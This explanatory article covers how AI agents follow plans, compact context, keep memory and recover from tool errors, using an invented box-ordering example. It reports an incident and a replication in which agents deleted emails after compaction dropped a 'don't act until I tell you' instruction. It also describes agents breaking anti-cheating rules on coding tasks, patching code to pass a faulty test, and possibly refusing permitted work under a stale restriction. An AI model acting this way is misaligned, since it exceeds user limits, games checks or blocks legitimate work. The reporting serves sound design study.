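An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops gets ½ for coverage, ½ for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a score of 0.63.

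All four models fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least closely. It was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they went through most of the same phases without instructions. Their small drops don't necessarily mean that the plan hardly influences them.

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show why that conclusion is unsafe. They picked tasks in which an agent could usefully read either of two records first, and wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record had priority. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read record A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The effects add up as follows, in percentage points:

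```
A-first vs B-first  =  A-first vs no plan  +  no plan vs B-first
       90.6         =         6.0          +        84.6
```

Removing the A-first plan changes little because the agent would probably have read A first anyway, but replacing it with the opposite plan changes almost all of the agent's choices. The agent's default can depend on how the data is laid out. In a separate sample of retail tasks, reversing the order of the account records cut Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan from 96.7% to zero. When given a plan, Luna always followed it, whichever order the records were in.

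A developer who wants to know whether an agent will follow Dana's edits should therefore try edits that conflict with what it usually does. Liu and colleagues did this by telling agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, and its order score was about 0.75, the score for performing all four phases in the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as the new plan required, but it also does that without a plan.

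The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks did. Li and colleagues chose cases where either order was harmless, kept the plan in view and measured only the first relevant choice. Liu and colleagues imposed an order that conflicted with the useful routine of reproducing a bug before fixing it. An agent may well follow Dana's instruction to check one supplier before another and still run its usual tests when told to skip them.

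Following a plan also doesn't guarantee a better result. Li and colleagues ran 40 tasks to completion with different plans and models, for a total of 1,080 runs. Compared with having no plan, the effect on success rates ranged from a 19.4-point fall to an 8.3-point rise. For the retail and airline tasks, the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the plans helped or hurt. In Liu's study, some agents reproduced the bug as the plan required, but wrote a faulty test in the process and then kept patching the code to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

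Repeating the plan was the most useful change Liu and colleagues tried. A reminder every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, though it clearly improved compliance with the plan only for DeepSeek-V3. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) suggests why reminders might help. Mehta and Datta replayed the same actions with and without the planning exchange in the history, and compared the model's internal state before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the two versions shrank about fourfold from the first action after planning to the second. The plan may lose influence, or the agent's first action may already carry the information the model needs.

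### Plans that people prefer and plans that help

Even if an agent follows its plan exactly, the person has to be able to recognise a good plan. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants said which plan they expected to help them answer faster and more accurately, then worked through one of the two, chosen at random, with a calculator or a search engine. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

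Some participants were simply better at the questions, so Balepur and colleagues estimated skill and difficulty separately, using a model from educational testing:

```
chance of a correct answer  =  sigmoid( γ · (θ − β) )
```

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A similar formula models the time taken. Because both plans address the same question, the plan with the lower β is more helpful.

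People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, were no better at identifying the more helpful plan, and neither was testing the same plans with a GPT-4o agent. Participants were about as successful with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so the mismatch between preference and helpfulness doesn't come from different plans suiting different people. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted helpfulness.

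These participants carried out the plans themselves, whereas Dana would hand hers to an agent. We can therefore only infer that people approving an agent's plan would judge it as poorly. But Oota and colleagues found something similar for agents. A model rated the quality of the ALFWorld plans, and its ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent then succeeded (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans for the ordinary loop scored 2.84 out of 3, yet it completed only 48% of the tasks.

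### What approval of a plan can settle

When Dana is asked to approve a plan, she can check it against how many boxes she wants, which suppliers she trusts and what she can spend. She is much less able to tell whether the steps will work, and she shouldn't assume they will because the plan reads well.

Her approval also doesn't make the agent follow the plan, which in an ordinary loop is only text in the context window. If the stock check has to come before the purchase, the harness should block `create_order` until `check_stock` has returned a number below the limit. It can enforce a spending cap and a list of permitted suppliers in the same way.

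Agents follow short plans more often than long ones, but a two-step plan doesn't show most of the decisions the agent will make within each step. For a long task, Dana could approve a few detailed steps at a time, and the agent could plan the next few once it has the results. This takes more of her time, so it makes most sense when the next steps involve spending money or contacting other people.

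### When step 3 becomes impossible

In this invented example, Dana approves the following plan:

1. Check the stock of 40 cm boxes, and stop if there are more than 200.
2. Find the supplier of the last order.
3. Order 500 of the same boxes from that supplier for no more than $400, to arrive by 16 October.
4. Add the delivery to the warehouse calendar.
5. Email the delivery date to the warehouse.

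The warehouse has 120 boxes left, and the last order came from Northfield Packaging. At step 3, Northfield's system returns: "40 cm box discontinued. 45 cm box available: 500 for $430, delivery 15 October." The agent can't carry out step 3 as approved, and it has to delay steps 4 and 5 because there is no delivery to announce yet.

| Possible change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search other suppliers for 40 cm boxes | Agent | It only reads information |
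| Buy 40 cm boxes from another supplier | Dana | She approved Northfield |
| Buy the 45 cm boxes for $430 | Dana | The product and the price both differ from the plan |
| Buy 450 of the 45 cm boxes for $387 | Dana | The price is within her limit, but the product and the quantity have changed |
| Enter 15 October in the calendar and the email | Agent, once Dana accepts that delivery | The date follows from the order she approved |

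The agent should check with Dana before making a change that alters the goal, one of her limits or a choice she made, or that adds an action with outside effects she hasn't approved. It can make other changes itself and mark them in the plan. In this case, it should tell her that the box is discontinued, show her the alternatives it found and highlight what would change in step 3.

Magentic-UI sends every new plan back to the user. Three participants in the study found this excessive when they had asked for the change themselves. If Dana replies, "Take the 45 cm boxes, $430 is fine," the harness can treat her message as approval of that change. It should ask again only if the revised plan contains another change, such as a delivery charge.

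Magentic-UI also relies on the model to detect when the plan needs changing. If the agent treats the 45 cm box as close enough to "the same boxes", it could place the order as part of step 3 without writing a new plan. A spending limit in the harness would stop the $430 order, but if the larger boxes cost $390, the order would go through unless the harness also compared the product code with the one Dana had approved.

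## How an agent remembers its tool use

When Northfield's system returns a message at step 3 that the 40 cm box is discontinued, the agent can use that information only while the message, or a note of it, is in the context window. To use it in next month's order, the agent also needs storage outside the window.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Long context refers to how much text a model can read at once, a long horizon refers to how many steps a task needs, and long-term memory means that information from one step or session is available in a later one. A model with a million-token window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. An agent with a small window can finish a long task if the harness keeps shortening its history.

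### How the history fills the context window

Suppose an agent's instructions and tool definitions take 8,000 tokens, and each step adds a 300-token call and a 3,000-token result. The history passes 200,000 tokens at the 59th step. Real tasks get this long. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs of some recent benchmarks produce several hundred thousand tokens on average.

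A model's answers get worse before its context window is full. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, calls this "context rot" and cites earlier work that measured drops of 13.9% to 85% even when all the relevant information was still there. This is a reason to shorten the history early. A harness can delete old tool results, replace the history with a summary, or have the agent write notes to a file, and many harnesses combine these methods.

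### Clearing old tool results

A system can delete old tool results without changing the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers who use Claude can turn this on. Once the input passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, Anthropic's system replaces all but the last three tool results with placeholders, starting with the oldest. The tool calls remain, so the model can still see that it fetched a price list, for example, and can fetch it again. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing.

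In the example above, the history passes the threshold at step 28, with 100,400 tokens. Clearing all but three results leaves about 25,400 tokens, and the agent can take another 23 steps before the next clearing. Each clearing reduces the caching discount on the next request, so developers can set a minimum amount to clear.

Clearing a tool result works well when the agent can fetch it again. It is riskier when the result is a warning that a system shows only once, or a price that has since changed.

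Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal information-search test. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have filled the context window. Anthropic gives neither the baseline score nor the number of tasks, so we can't tell how many more questions the agent got right.

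Salle and colleagues found no such gain from a similar method, but they compared it with a harness that already summarised the history, so their agents could continue past a full context window either way. Clearing probably helps most when the agent would otherwise run out of room.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, usually written by the same model. In outline:

```
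if tokens(history) > threshold:
    summary = model(history + "summarise this for whoever continues the task")
    history = standing instructions + summary + last k steps
```

Harnesses differ in when they compact the message history and what they keep word for word. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 90% of the context window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's software development kit starts at 100,000 tokens and replaces the entire message history, including the person's first request. In Anthropic's illustration, more than fifty exchanges shrink to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, which is 2% to 3% of the original. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original request next to the summary, along with the agent's last action and its result. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that also keeps recent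 turns word for word.

The summary also depends on the instruction used to prompt it. In its default instruction, Anthropic asks the model to include the user's request and any constraints, the current state, discoveries, next steps, and other context such as preferences and promises. Developers can replace this instruction if summaries keep omitting something they need.

Salle and colleagues tested how compaction affects task scores. In one coding harness, OpenCode, they varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks included rebuilding command-line programs and reproducing the code behind machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing the papers' code when the harness compacted at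 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more.

They also tried other ways to compact, and none clearly beat a plain summary written by the agent's own model. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, Opus's score on the research papers changed little, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The tests were small, with three papers and two runs per paper for each arrangement, but they suggest that developers should test a compaction method on the model they plan to use. Training could also help. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes writing the summary part of the agent's reinforcement learning, so the model practises both summarising a task and continuing from the summary.

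On these benchmarks, agents can recover from a poor summary because most of their work is in files they can reread. On other kinds of tasks, they may have to rediscover what they knew, which takes extra tokens and time. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries become less predictable in length and content as the history grows.

### How a summary can drop a restriction

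A restriction is harder to recover than a file, because it may exist only in the person's message. In this invented example, the harness compacts Dana's search for a new supplier:

| | In the history before compaction | In the summary after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find us a new supplier for cardboard boxes." | Choose a new supplier for cardboard boxes |
| Restriction | "Don't contact anyone until I've seen the list." | |
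| Progress | Price lists and web pages from 14 suppliers | Three suppliers shortlisted on price and delivery time |
| Next step | Show Dana the list | Get quotes from the three suppliers |

The summary's account of the goal and the progress is true. But an agent that reads only the summary will probably email the suppliers, and it has no sign that anything is missing.

Something similar may have happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she told it to, and it started deleting them anyway. In a statement that Willison quotes, she said that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to Yue. The cause isn't certain, because Windows Central's *Meta's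 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) then tested a similar case under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After the context was compacted at 100,000 tokens and the agent received a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary no longer contained the restriction.

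When the researchers restated the restriction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. It had the same summary, which could still list deletion as the next step. Restoring a lost instruction helps, but a harness that requires approval for each deletion would protect Dana more reliably.

### How often instructions are lost

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as asking before taking an action, and inserted each one into long records of chats, tool use and web research. Summaries of those records kept 17% of the constraints on average. Agents are supposed to follow such constraints but can finish the task without them, which may be why summaries written to continue the task leave them out.

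Several things affected the result:

- With records of tool use only 10,000 tokens long, some summaries kept about 90% of the constraints, and the share fell as the records grew.
- Constraints near the end of the record usually survived more often than those at the start.
- Marking a constraint as important and saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised one summariser's rate from 9% to 24%.
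- Summaries kept constraints on how to work least often.

Most of the summarisers were fairly small open models, and the researchers built many of the records by joining separate conversations on similar topics. The low average may therefore overstate the losses in a commercial product. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in one setting but 6.7% in another.

Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code and found a much higher overall rate, with the next summary keeping 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone. If Dana asks for a table with delivery times and tells the agent not to contact anyone, the agent will probably remember the table but is more likely to forget the limit on contact. The exact rates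 are uncertain because a language model judged which constraints survived, and a second model judged that 24.5% had been lost, rather than 19%.

Losses can also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating that appeared once, in the first message of a programming task: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Part of this rise may come from which runs lasted long enough to reach the later summaries, since the figures pool models that compacted at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

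The prompt explicitly asked the summariser for constraints that should persist, so asking isn't enough to ensure they are kept. Losing the rules didn't explain when agents began to cheat, because in these runs cheating started before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule might also have been less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### Keeping restrictions out of the summary

A more reliable method is to store constraints separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraint into a list. The harness then attached the list to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of record.

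They also asked a model to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone (guessing would give 50%) and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. The method needed no change to the main model or the summariser, and reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token record.

A working harness would also have to remove outdated entries. Once Dana has seen the list of suppliers and chosen one, "don't contact anyone" no longer applies. If the entry stays, the agent may refuse to place her order or keep asking for permission she has already given.

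Keeping the original request word for word, as *RECAP* does, protects restrictions that Dana gave at the start, but not a correction she made halfway through. Developers can put permanent rules in the standing instructions, which usually stay in place when the harness replaces the conversation. Restrictions that come up during the task need a list or some other record that the summariser can't shorten.

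### Notes kept in files

An agent can also save information itself. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a folder that the developer controls. Before clearing begins, Claude receives a warning so that it can copy anything important into a file. For Dana's search, it could write:

```
suppliers.md
- Northfield: 40 cm box discontinued (checked 7 Oct)
- Three suppliers shortlisted; details in shortlist.csv
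- Dana: do not contact anyone until she has seen the list
```

On Anthropic's internal search test, clearing and the memory tool together improved performance by 39%, compared with 29% for clearing alone. Adding the memory tool to clearing therefore improved performance by about 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). The missing sample size matters even more for a difference this small.

Giving an agent access to its full history doesn't replace good notes. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the history to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on the research papers for the two newer models, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent can search the file when it needs a missing price, but little would prompt it to look for a restriction that its notes leave out.

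### Events, facts and procedures

Notes can outlast a task, and an agent that works with Dana every month can accumulate many. Separating them by what they record helps, because different kinds of notes go wrong in different ways.

| Kind of memory | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | On 7 October, Dana accepted 500 boxes of 45 cm for $430 | The agent treats one decision as a general rule |
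| Fact | Northfield no longer sells the 40 cm box | Northfield starts selling it again |
| Procedure | To reorder boxes, check the stock, find the last order, then create the new one | A tool changes and a step stops working |

Researchers often call an agent's memory of events episodic, its memory of facts semantic, and its memory of procedures procedural. The boundaries between them can shift in use, since an agent may infer a fact from several events or a procedure from several successful tasks. Keeping records of the original events lets a person check whether the inference was justified.

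*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a system at Meta that adjusts how a video service divides its budget among its sources of recommendations. Its agent stores observations, its own assessments, and past decisions with their measured outcomes separately, so it can compare a judgement such as "this source is improving" with the numbers that led to it.

### One memory from writing to revision

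Suppose the agent finishes Dana's order and writes down the procedure for next time. Yang and colleagues point out that the first version matters a great deal for later use. A long record takes up more space whenever the agent retrieves it, and a short one may omit a detail the agent needs. For example, "Check stock, then order" takes up little space but leaves out the limit of 200 boxes.

The harness stores the procedure with a date, a link to the original task and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the procedure's meaning. When Dana next needs boxes, the harness compares her request with the stored memories and puts the best matches into the context window. This resembles tool retrieval, except that the agent may have written the entries itself.

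*Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated a small town of 25 characters, introduced an influential way to rank memories:

```
score  =  w1·recency + w2·importance + w3·relevance
recency  =  0.995 ^ (hours since the memory was last retrieved)
```

A language model rated each memory's importance when the system stored it. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The researchers scaled all three values to between 0 and 1 and gave them equal weights.

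Suppose the agent last used the box procedure 240 hours ago. Two hours ago, it also stored a note that the finance team now requires a cost code for every purchase. With weights of 1:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure for ordering boxes | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| Note about cost codes | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.59 |

The ten-day-old procedure outranks the fresh note because it closely matches the request. Dana would usually want that, but if the harness retrieves only one memory, the agent will follow the old procedure without the new code. The procedure would have to go unused for about 331 hours, or two weeks, before the fresh note outranked it.

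The score also doesn't measure whether a memory is true. Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, so the recency of a wrong procedure that the agent retrieves every week never drops very far. The agent may also misuse a memory it retrieves, since it still has to decide whether the memory fits the present task.

If the order fails because the cost code is missing, somebody has to revise the memory. The agent could edit the procedure, delete it or add a second one, but the second would contradict the first. Yang and colleagues list several systems that handle revision differently. Mem0 extracts possible memories from a conversation and decides whether to add, update or delete entries, while MemoryBank lets memories fade according to a forgetting curve. Fading saves space, but the agent may lose a rarely used restriction that matters more than a frequently used shortcut.

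### Stored procedures and skills

A stored procedure saves an agent from working out the same sequence of tool calls again. It can be a program that the harness runs or written advice that the model reads.

The agent in *Voyager* (2023) saved what it learned as programs. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, writing code for tasks such as crafting a tool. When the code worked, the agent stored it with a description and could later retrieve it for use in a harder task. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. The stored programs account for only part of this gain, because the comparison was between whole systems and Voyager also chose its own goals and corrected its code after errors.

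*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) applied the idea to websites. A model read records of completed tasks, picked out common routines and replaced specific details with blanks. "Search for cardboard boxes" could become "search for {product}", which the agent could also use to find tape. The success rate on WebArena rose from 23.5% to 35.5%, and the relative gain on Mind2Web was 24.6%.

Both systems learned mainly from success. *ReasoningBank* (2025) also extracts lessons from failed attempts, such as the need to check every page of search results before answering. It stores them as short pieces of advice rather than exact sequences of actions, which makes them easier to apply to a different website. On WebArena, it raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points over agents without memory, depending on the model. Those agents were stronger than the one in the 2024 study, so the smaller gain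 doesn't show that the newer memory is worse.

Yang and colleagues survey several methods that researchers had developed by 2026 to manage larger collections. Among these, agentic plan caching saves templates of earlier plans, Agent KB shares experience between different agent harnesses, and ACE makes small changes to its notes and merges duplicates instead of rewriting everything.

The agent in *CORAL* learns from measured outcomes, whereas many other agents rely on a model to judge whether their last attempt succeeded. Every three days, the agent changes the settings of a live service, and Meta measures the effect in an A/B experiment, which gives the new settings to only some users. The result goes back into the agent's memory. Azhar and colleagues report that the decisions improved over successive rounds and that one deployment raised engagement without extra serving costs. The final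 round combined several decision cycles, so comparing rounds doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

### Repeated errors and procedures that go stale

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), by Xiong and colleagues, found that when a new task closely resembled one stored in the agent's memory, the agent tended to produce a very similar output. This helped when the stored example was correct, but when it was wrong, the agent often repeated the error, and saving the new attempt could spread the error to later tasks.

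The check before storage matters because an agent can repeat a mistake that was stored as a success. Suppose the agent orders boxes from the wrong warehouse account and receives a normal confirmation. A model that is given only the confirmation could label the task a success and store the procedure. Next month, the agent would use the wrong account again, and the earlier "success" would make that choice look better supported. ReasoningBank has a similar problem because a model classifies attempts as successes or failures without access to the correct answer. Storing a link to the evidence would at least let Dana trace the mistake and find other memories that came from it.

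A correct procedure can also become wrong when the tool changes. If the supplier renames an argument from `quantity` to `count`, the old call will probably fail and the agent can look up the new definition. A change in what `quantity` means is worse. If it now counts packs of ten, the same call for 500 would order 5,000 boxes without causing an error.

*CORAL* limits this problem by remembering only the last three cycles, or nine days, because older results may no longer apply. Azhar and colleagues chose this limit as a sensible default and didn't test others. The limit suits a service whose users and content change quickly, but it would be a poor choice for Dana, who may order boxes once a month. The *Generative Agents* formula still gives a nine-day-old memory a recency of 0.34, and the agent can easily retrieve it.

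A harness could link each procedure to the tool definitions the agent used when writing it. If a definition changes, the harness could mark the procedure for checking before the agent uses it again. This would catch a new argument or description, but not a change the provider made only in the code. For a large purchase, the agent should still compare the quantity and total price with what Dana asked for. Azhar and colleagues say that deciding when to revise or remove outdated and conflicting memories remains an open question.

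### What people can inspect, correct and delete

Text memories are easier to inspect and edit than memories held in a model's parameters or internal states, but Dana may not be able to open them. Anthropic's memory files are stored on the developer's system, so the developer decides whether to give her a page where she can read, correct and delete them.

Summaries vary more in whether people can read them. Developers who use Anthropic's kit for their own applications can read the summary. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that the company describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so Dana can't check it for her restriction. She could ask the agent which limits it is following, but its answer might be incomplete.

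Dana may also see an old tool result on her screen that the agent can no longer read, because with Anthropic's context editing the application keeps the full conversation while the model receives a shortened version. She could likewise see her own instructions after the agent has lost them, if an application keeps displaying messages that compaction has removed. A marker where the content was removed, with the current list of restrictions beside it, would show her what the agent still has.

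Correcting a memory may require more than one edit. If Dana changes a supplier's address in a file, the old address may remain in a summary of the current task or in a procedure based on the file. Deleting an entry can leave the same kind of copies, so a useful delete button would show which later memories came from the entry and let her remove those too. Logs kept for reviewers are a separate record, and the button shouldn't imply that it deletes them as well.

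The harness should also record where each memory came from. "Dana prefers Northfield" might be something she said or something the agent guessed from two orders, and she can judge it only if she knows which. A remembered preference is a default for when she hasn't said what she wants, and it doesn't give the agent permission to act.

If Dana asks for "the usual boxes" in November, the agent can suggest the 45 cm boxes she ordered in October. It shouldn't treat her approval of the $430 October order as approval of a new one. If she asks for 40 cm boxes instead, the agent should use that size for this order and ask before changing the size it remembers as her usual.

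## How results from the environment correct the agent

The agent learned from Northfield's system that the 40 cm box was discontinued, which it could not have learned from Dana or her plan. People correct agents too, but on most tasks an agent gets feedback from its tools far more often. That feedback helps only if the agent notices the problem, works out the cause and changes what it does next.

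The reply also isn't the same thing as the result. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, keep the two apart in their notation:

```
Exec( d, u; s )  →  ( f, s′ )
```

When tool d runs with arguments u in environment state s, it returns feedback f, which the agent reads, and leaves the environment in a new state s′. When the agent places an order, for example, f is the message "Order confirmed" and s′ includes the order that Northfield will ship.

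### What each kind of feedback can reveal

| Feedback | Example from Dana's order | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned data | "45 cm box available: 500 for $430" | Facts for the next call | Whether the data is current, complete or correct |
| Error message | "Unknown argument: quantity" | That a call went wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Whether the action took effect anyway |
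| Test | A rule that the total may not exceed $430 | Whether the result meets a written condition | Anything the condition leaves out |
| Check of the final state | Reading the saved order back | What the call changed | Whether Dana wanted that change, unless the check compares it with her request |

Reading the order back is usually the most informative of these because it doesn't rely on what the first call reported. It requires another call, and that call can also return old data.

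### One failed call, from detection to verification

Suppose Dana has accepted 500 of the 45 cm boxes for $430. The agent calls `create_order` and gets back "Request timed out after 30 seconds."

1. **Detection.** The harness marks the result as an error, so the agent can hardly miss it.
2. **Diagnosis.** Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the action they call for. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, change the arguments after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after one it can't fix, such as a missing permission. Other errors are ambiguous. A timeout looks temporary, but it shows only that no reply arrived in time, and Northfield may already have the order.
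3. **Retry.** The agent therefore looks through the open orders first and calls `create_order` again only if the order isn't there. A blind retry could buy 1,000 boxes. Some services accept a unique key with each order and ignore a second request that carries the same key, which makes retrying safer.
4. **Verification.** The agent reads the saved order and compares the product, quantity, price, date and address with what Dana accepted.

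The last step matters even when nothing has failed. Suppose the retry returns "Order confirmed: $430, delivery 15 October", but Northfield's account still lists the company's old warehouse as the default address. The call has succeeded, but the order will go to the wrong place. To find the mistake, the agent has to check the address and know the correct one. If it takes the address from last year's orders, which went to the old warehouse, it will find nothing wrong.

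### What correction is worth

The 36% chance of getting 50 independent steps right, at 98% each, assumes that the agent repairs nothing. If e is the chance of an error at each step and c is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, the chance of finishing n steps without an unrepaired error is

```
P  =  ( 1 − e·(1 − c) )^n

c = 0:      0.98^50   ≈  36%
c = 0.8:    0.996^50  ≈  82%
```

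Repairing 80% of errors helps as much as cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.4%. To reach 95%, the agent would have to repair about 95% of its errors.

The errors that remain are also harder to see. Suppose 80 of every 100 errors produce an error message and the other 20 are silent. If the agent repairs 90% of the errors with messages and 40% of the silent ones, 8 errors with messages and 12 silent errors remain. The share of errors that are silent has risen from 20% to 60%.

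In real agents, an error at one step can change the chance of an error at another, and some errors are more likely to be repaired than others. The formula accounts for neither. If the agent picks the wrong supplier at step 2, the order, the calendar entry and the email will all be wrong. A failed call can also make the agent more likely to repeat it. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on very small models in which a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Some errors are harder to repair because the misunderstanding that caused them can also keep the agent from noticing them when it checks its work.

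Dependence between steps can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes. If every step succeeds in the easier half of tasks and 96% of steps succeed in the other half, the average success rate per step is still 98%, but the agent completes about 56% of 50-step tasks without any repairs. The calculation is useful for comparing designs, but a developer has to measure whole tasks to know how often an agent finishes them.

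### Reflexion and the doubts about self-correction

*Reflexion* (2023) was an influential early way to learn from a failed attempt without retraining the model. In outline:

```
lessons = none
until the attempts run out:
    result, feedback = run_agent(task, lessons)
    if feedback shows success:  return result
    lessons = lessons + model("what went wrong?", result, feedback)
```

After a failed box order, the lesson might be "look up the supplier's ID before creating the order".

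The method needs a signal that the attempt failed. A widely cited early study, which Chen and colleagues review in *The Horizon Gap*, removed that signal and asked models to correct their reasoning unaided. The models' accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell. This lowered hopes that a model could fix an answer just by rereading it.

More accurate models do not always repair a larger share of their own errors. In a 2025 comparison that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model tested answered 94% correctly and repaired only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in the reasoning. The strongest model would still have far fewer of its original errors left, about five per 100 questions compared with about 25 for GPT-3.5, before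 counting any correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

### Faults that produce no error message

An agent with tools gets outside feedback, but it may not recognise when that feedback is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Most of the 1,920 runs included one planned fault. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed argument produced an error message. In the fourth kind of fault, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%.

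Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had worked. If one result in twenty were wrong with no error message and these rates held, only about a tenth of the agents' warnings would concern a wrong result. The detection rates are approximate because another model judged them from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as missing it.

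Wrong values seemed to do little damage to the final state. Agents that received one ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Losing a tool was clearly more damaging, with only 39.9% of runs reaching the fault-free state. But the final state may not show all the harm from wrong values, because Kraishan changed what the agent read and left the environment intact. An agent that receives a wrong price may change nothing in the environment and still give Dana the wrong figure.

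Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to check results made models better at noticing faults. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. When told to check every result, two Claude models detected 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Earlier work had found that a short warning helped models judge a single output. Kraishan suggests that such warnings may work less well when the model is in the middle of a task.

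Code can do some of this checking. Woo and colleagues cite a system that adds a notice to a tool result, naming the condition the result violates and the tools available for recovery. The system raised the success rate on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. For Dana's order, a harness could compare the delivery address with the one she approved and detect the old warehouse's address even if the agent missed it.

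### Choosing the right repair

An agent that notices a fault must still work out what kind it is. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks with faulty tools and made sure that each task could still be solved. The best of twelve models solved 51.3%. On average, the models solved 58% of the tasks in which a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format, but only about 26% of those in which the tool didn't receive the call's arguments correctly.

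After the first failed call, agents most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. A model's retry rate was a poor predictor of its performance, since the best model and some weak ones all retried often.

Tian and colleagues then gave five models a second chance at the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised overall accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Agents can therefore recover from many faults that they can't diagnose. The researchers could give these hints because they had planted each fault and knew from the reference answer when the agent had failed. A harness in real use seldom has that information.

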